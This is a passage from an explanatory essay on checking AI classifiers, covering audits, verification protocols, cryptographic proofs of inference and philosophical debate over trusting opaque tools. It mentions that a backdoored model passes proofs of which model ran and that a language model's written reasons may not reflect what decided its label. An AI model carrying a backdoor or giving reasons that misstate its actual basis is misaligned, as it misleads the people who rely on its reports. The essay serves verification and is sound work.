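where the margin is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots. For 52% against 48%, that is 4.8 / 0.04 = 120 ballots, compared with 3,860. But AI tools usually make more mistakes than ballot scanners. Every opposing comment that the tool had counted as support would add 175 to the number people must read, and every error in the other direction would subtract only 154. Comparison audits therefore suit tools that are nearly always right.

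Officials in Merced County, California, audited labelling software in this way in 2011. The county's voting system couldn't report how it had read each ballot, so a doctoral student wrote a program to read images of all 7,120. The auditors first posted the program's labels online. Four people then contributed two digits each to the starting number for a public random-number program, which picked 198 ballots. The student's program had read all 198 correctly, which was enough to confirm a mayor's 192-vote lead in its count.

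*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) adapts the idea to accounts, where auditors want to know how much of the money in a set of transactions has been misstated. The auditors use an AI tool's predictions to help choose which transactions to read. Good predictions reduce the work, and the method learns to ignore useless ones, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the tool.

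All of this depends on having a trustworthy record to check against. The course notes *Auditing Elections* call an audit that relies on an untrustworthy paper trail "security theater". People who audit an AI tool likewise need the original items and a complete list of them. If the supplier provides the copies, it can alter an item to fit its label or leave the item out.

According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, seven US states required risk-limiting audits as of August 2026. These audits protect totals well because changing a total usually means corrupting many items, and a random sample will probably include some of them. They are little help with the 50 hidden items. By the comparison rule, confirming an election decided by 50 votes out of ten million would take 960,000 draws.

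### Proofs that a classifier is close to the best possible

A random sample can show that a classifier errs on 11% of items, but a customer may also want to know whether the supplier could have built a better one, which the sample can't show. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a customer can check this with fewer labels than it would take to train a classifier. The supplier may lie, so the check must catch false claims.

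For example, suppose every item has a score from 0 to 1, and the classifier flags the items above some cutoff. The supplier claims that no cutoff has an error rate below 10%. Its evidence is two groups: positives that score below 0.4, which make up 10% of all items, and non-positives that score above 0.6, which make up another 10%. A cutoff of 0.4 or higher misses all those positives, and a lower one wrongly flags all those non-positives, so every cutoff errs on at least 10% of items. To check the claim, the customer only has to confirm the sizes of the two groups with a modest random sample. A classifier that errs on 11% of items is then within one percentage point of the lowest error rate any cutoff could achieve.

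Training a classifier with d separate cutoffs takes a number of labels roughly proportional to d, but checking it with the supplier's help takes only about √d. If d is 10,000, checking needs around a hundredth as many labels, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The guarantee is fairly loose, since the error rate may be about twice the best possible, but getting even that guarantee without the supplier's help would take about d labels.

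In another of the protocols, the customer asks the supplier to look up labels for chosen items, including some whose labels the customer already knows. As with planted test items, the supplier can't tell which these are, so it risks getting caught if it lies.

The paper also describes a class of classifiers for which checking takes about as many labels as training. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds protocols for further classes of yes-or-no functions, but these are still mathematically much simpler than a large neural network.

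### Proofs of which model ran

A supplier might charge for a large model and secretly run a small one. Cryptography can rule this out. The supplier first publishes a commitment to its model, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it from the given input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

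The proofs are quick to check but slow to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that for Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives 2.2 seconds per picture for an older image classifier, and 150 seconds per token (a word or part of one) for a language model with eight billion weights. In November 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured about one token a second for a much smaller model, with 0.27 billion weights, on an ordinary processor. The systems and machines differ, so these figures give only a rough idea of how long proofs take.

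Proofs for ten million pictures would take one machine about eight months at 2.2 seconds each, which is feasible with enough machines. Proofs for ten million texts would take the same machine about 123 years, because each one takes 388 seconds.

The customer can get most of the benefit by checking only a sample. The supplier first commits to its model and to all ten million answers. The customer then draws 1,000 items at random and asks for proofs of those answers. Making the proofs takes about four and a half days at 388 seconds each. If the supplier had used a different model for even 1% of the items, the sample would almost certainly include some of them. If it had done so for only 50 items, the sample would probably include none.

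*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that takes less computation and checks only parts of each calculation. The supplier commits to all the intermediate values, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals a selection of them. The customer can check these in about 12 milliseconds, but the proof is 3.4 megabytes instead of 0.18. Because most of the calculation goes unchecked, this is weaker evidence than a full proof.

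A supplier can also use such proofs to support a claimed test score, by proving that the committed model gave particular answers on a test set. The score means little if the supplier saw the test items before committing to the model, so the customer should reveal them only afterwards.

Even a perfect proof shows only which calculation took place. If the model mistakes spiral arms for gravitational lenses, the supplier can still prove that the model ran exactly as specified. A model with a backdoor also passes, because the backdoor is part of the model the supplier committed to. Proving that the training followed the agreed procedure wouldn't rule out a backdoor either, unless the customer also controlled the random numbers used in training. People still need reference labels for a random sample to find out how often the answers are correct.

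## Must people understand how a tool works before they rely on it?

A proof can show which model ran, and random samples, planted items and comparisons between tools help people count right and wrong answers. None of these methods explains how the model works. Philosophers disagree about whether such counts are enough to justify believing what a tool reports, or whether somebody must also understand how it reached its answer.

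### Computations that nobody can follow

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know every step that bears on whether its result is justified, and essentially opaque to someone who could never know them all. Mathematicians can go through a proof line by line, but a large simulation takes more steps in a few seconds than anyone could check in a lifetime.

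Humphreys was writing about simulations, where scientists at least choose the rules themselves. Neural networks have the further problem that their numbers rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as the curve of an arc around a galaxy, even though anyone with a copy of the network can read all the numbers and repeat any of the multiplications.

The best reason to want to understand how a tool works is that this can reveal a weakness before any test does. Anyone who knew how the Kepler pipeline searches for planets could tell that it would tend to miss those with irregular transits. Testing it with planted planets could not show this.

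### Reliability in place of understanding

Durán and Formanek (2018) accept in *Grounds for trust* that most scientific computing is opaque, but argue that people can still gain knowledge from it. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If today's good cup came from one, tomorrow's will probably be good too, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

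Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a computation is reliable. The strongest is verification and validation, which means checking that the program does the mathematics correctly and that its results match observations. The others are robustness analysis (checking whether different models give the same result), the past successes and failures of the techniques, and expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

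Audit samples and planted items are forms of validation. Robustness analysis seems weaker than Durán and Formanek suggest. In their example, two simulations of an epidemic agreed closely on when it would peak and differed by 5% to 10% on how many people it would affect. But both used the same starting conditions, so a mistake in those conditions could have shifted both peaks, just as two classifiers can share an error.

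Reliabilists have a strong argument when a tool searches a large collection. Its precision depends on how common positives are in the collection, which can't be learned from the tool itself. Someone who understood every weight in a network would still have to count errors in a sample to learn that only 8% of its flags were right.

However, a tool can be reliable for one kind of belief and not for another. In the invented collection of ten million items, the tool labels 99% of them correctly, so by Goldman's standard a person is justified in believing its label for a random item. The person is not justified in believing that a flagged item is a positive, because eleven out of twelve such beliefs are false.

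Durán and Formanek also want people to have reasons for trusting the checks themselves, but admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. For example, an audit relies on reviewers, whose errors someone else must measure, and that person can make errors too. In practice, people can stop checking when the remaining doubt is too small to change what they would do.

### Objections and revisions

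*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) reports that Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that a high success rate is not enough to call software reliable. Suppose face-recognition software has a long record of identifying the right suspects, and then it names an innocent person. The error hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys thinks one error this serious can be reason enough to stop calling the software reliable.

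Durán replies that people can run the software again to see whether the error was a random glitch. This won't help much with most classifiers, which always give the same answer for the same picture. He also suggests, more usefully, that people suspend their trust when conditions change, for example when everyone starts wearing masks, and restore it once they have shown that the software works under the new conditions.

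The hardest cases are those in which nobody thought to check the thing that went wrong. NarxCare, which doctors use to assess patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán proposes outside scrutiny, including checking the patient's history in critical cases like hers. He acknowledges that this partly returns the judgement to people.

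Humphreys's objection seems stronger as a reason not to act on a match than as a reason not to believe it. One false match in 10,000 barely changes how likely the next match is to be right. But it may remind people that even a very small chance of error is too high if a match alone can send someone to prison.

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that to count as reliable, a tool must be right more often when its errors do more harm. They borrow the example of someone who remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays. That memory may be good enough if a mistake would mean a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous. They don't say how to calculate the required accuracy.

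Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the person and the tool must be reliable together. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Since most users can't assess a system themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need a description of the system's main parts and the problems its developers expect, so this version of reliabilism requires some knowledge of how a tool works. They add that an explanation may be ethically necessary in many sensitive uses.

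*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) sorts the evidence for reliability into three groups: technical performance, how well the tool fits with established science, and whether it survives debate and replication by others. To illustrate why performance alone is not enough, Durán uses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who were wanted or convicted. The network had an AUC of 0.954, where 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting.

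Durán calls the network unreliable because nothing in it reflects what scientists know about the causes of crime. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but requiring every tool to reflect known causes would exclude tools that work for reasons nobody has discovered yet. A simpler objection is that the labels recorded convictions and warrants, which are not the same as crimes. The photographs of the two groups may also have differed in something irrelevant, such as how often people smiled, and a test with random labels cannot rule that out. And if one person in a hundred were wanted or convicted, a network that was right about 90% of each group would still flag mostly the wrong people, since only about 8% of those it flagged would be wanted or convicted.

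### When a tool only makes suggestions

Philosophers of science have long distinguished discovery (how people come up with an idea) from justification (how they show that it is true). A chemist can get an idea from a dream and still justify it by experiment. On this view, it does little harm if people don't understand how a tool works when the tool only proposes candidates that they then test by other means.

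Mathematicians used a neural network in this way to study knots. They suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic property called its signature, and trained the network to predict one from the other. It was right about 78% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. They then measured which geometric quantities affected its predictions most, guessed a formula, revised it when they found counterexamples, and proved a theorem. The proof does not depend on the network's predictions being right.

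A tool that suggests objects for a telescope to confirm fits this pattern well. If a spectrum shows that two galaxies are at different distances, it doesn't matter why the network picked them out. But this works only if the confirmation happens, and most Euclid candidates will probably never get a spectrum. If another network takes over the experts' grading, the catalogue will depend on opaque tools at both stages.

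Opacity also still matters for the lenses that the network leaves out, since follow-up observations never reach them.

When a tool's label is the final decision about a person, nobody tests the label afterwards, so the argument from discovery does not apply. A reliabilist can still point to the tool's high measured precision, but that figure describes a group of people rather than the person being judged.

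### From a group to one person

Suppose 80% of the patients a drug-monitoring tool flags are misusing prescriptions, but only 10% of flagged patients with medicated pets are. A flagged woman whose dog takes medication belongs to both groups. She also belongs to others, such as flagged patients over 60, and each group has its own rate of misuse. It is hard to choose which rate to apply to her, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

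Narrow groups contain few cases, which makes their error rates hard to estimate. An audit of 400 flagged patients might include four with medicated pets. If the tool was wrong about three of them, its true error rate for such patients could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Matching the woman on more details would soon leave nobody else in the group.

Checking a group of patients helps somewhat. Suppose two tools have equally good test scores, but for the same thousand patients one gives an average risk of 80% and the other 10%. Checking a random hundred of those patients will show that at least one tool is badly wrong about the group, and its developers can then correct it. This improves the estimates for the group as a whole, but it doesn't show whether this particular woman has misused anything.

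For astronomers the problem is mild, because they observe many candidates and mainly care how many turn out to be lenses. A patient gets only one decision and bears all the harm if it is wrong. An explanation can help her challenge that decision in a way an error rate can't. If the clinic tells her which prescriptions led to the flag, she can point out that they were for her dog.

### Explanations as evidence

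LIME, a well-known explanation method, fits a simple model that imitates the tool's behaviour on items similar to the one being explained. Durán describes a tool that predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and a lack of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can quickly judge whether those reasons are sensible.

Explanations sometimes expose a shortcut that test scores don't show. Durán describes a classifier meant to distinguish huskies from wolves that relied on the snow in the background. It would score well on any test set in which only the wolves stood in snow. But the researchers had trained it on pictures chosen to teach it this mistake. The example therefore shows that an explanation can reveal a shortcut, but not how often explanations reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected.

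Better tests can reveal shortcuts too. Zech and colleagues needed only their pneumonia network's scores to suspect that it was partly recognising the hospital.

Inspecting how a tool works is most useful when the tool is ordinary code. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds after launch because guidance software from the Ariane 4 tried to store a velocity in a number format that was too small. The software had worked on the older rocket, so its track record did not reveal the fault. According to Durán, formal verification of the code would have found it. A neural network's faults are harder to find because they are usually spread over many weights.

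An explanation can also be correct and still mislead. For the complaint-sorting tool from the section on new data, a perfect explanation of any flag would be that the message contains "refund". This sounds like a sensible reason to flag a complaint, but the explanation is the same in world A, where three quarters of the flagged messages are complaints, and in world B, where only one quarter are. A manager who found it convincing would trust the tool equally in both worlds.

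Language models can write out reasons for their labels, as the model that screened abstracts for Malik and Goodlad did. These reasons are also output from the model and may not describe what determined the label. People can test a stated reason by changing the detail it cites and running the model again. If the label stays the same, that detail was probably not decisive.

Explanations therefore seem more useful for finding a tool's faults than for showing that it can be trusted. A doctor who sees that a diagnosis depends on the brand of the X-ray machine has good reason to reject it. If the diagnosis depends on a shadow in the lung, the tool may still be wrong about what the shadow means, and only comparing its diagnoses with reference labels can show how often that happens.

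### When acting on a flag is worthwhile

How reliable a flag has to be depends on what people will do about it. Acting on a flagged item pays when

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

Here p is the chance that the flag is right, which for a flagged item chosen at random is the tool's precision. The benefit is what people gain by acting on a correct flag, and the harm is what they lose by acting on a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. In the ten-million-item collection, the tool raises 11.1 wrong flags for every right one, so acting on a flag is worthwhile only if the benefit is more than 11.1 times the harm.

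Suppose the items are galaxy images, a follow-up observation takes an hour, and astronomers think a confirmed gravitational lens is worth 21 hours of telescope time. Following up a correct flag then gains them the equivalent of 20 hours, and following up a wrong one wastes one hour. At a precision of 8.3%, the expected gain per flag is 0.083 × 20 = 1.7 hours and the expected loss is 0.917 × 1 = 0.9 hours, so following up is worthwhile. With 400 audited flags, the precision could be as low as 5.6%, but following up would still be worthwhile because the benefit would only have to be about 17 times the harm, and here it is 20 times.

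But observing all 108,900 flagged objects would take over 12 years without a break, so the astronomers would have to start with the highest-scoring ones and use the precision measured among those to decide when to stop.

Now suppose the items are people's financial records, and a flag leads directly to an accusation of fraud. If accusing an innocent person does ten times as much harm as catching a guilty one does good, p must be above 10/11, or 91%. At 8%, the company would accuse 99,900 innocent people to catch 9,000 guilty ones. To reach 91% with the same recall, the tool could wrongly flag only about 900 people, or 0.009% of the innocent. Some would reject the calculation because they don't think a gain to the public can make up for an injustice to one person.

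The company can do much better if it treats the flag as a suggestion and has people investigate. If a reviewer misjudges 3% of guilty people and 3% of innocent people, about 74% of the people whose flags the reviewer upholds will be guilty. That is still too low for an accusation. A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise it to about 99%, provided the two make their mistakes independently and the second doesn't know what the first decided.

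An investigation can harm the person investigated, for example if their employer hears of it. By the same rule, investigating every flag is worthwhile only if the harm to an innocent person is less than about one eleventh of the benefit from investigating a guilty one.
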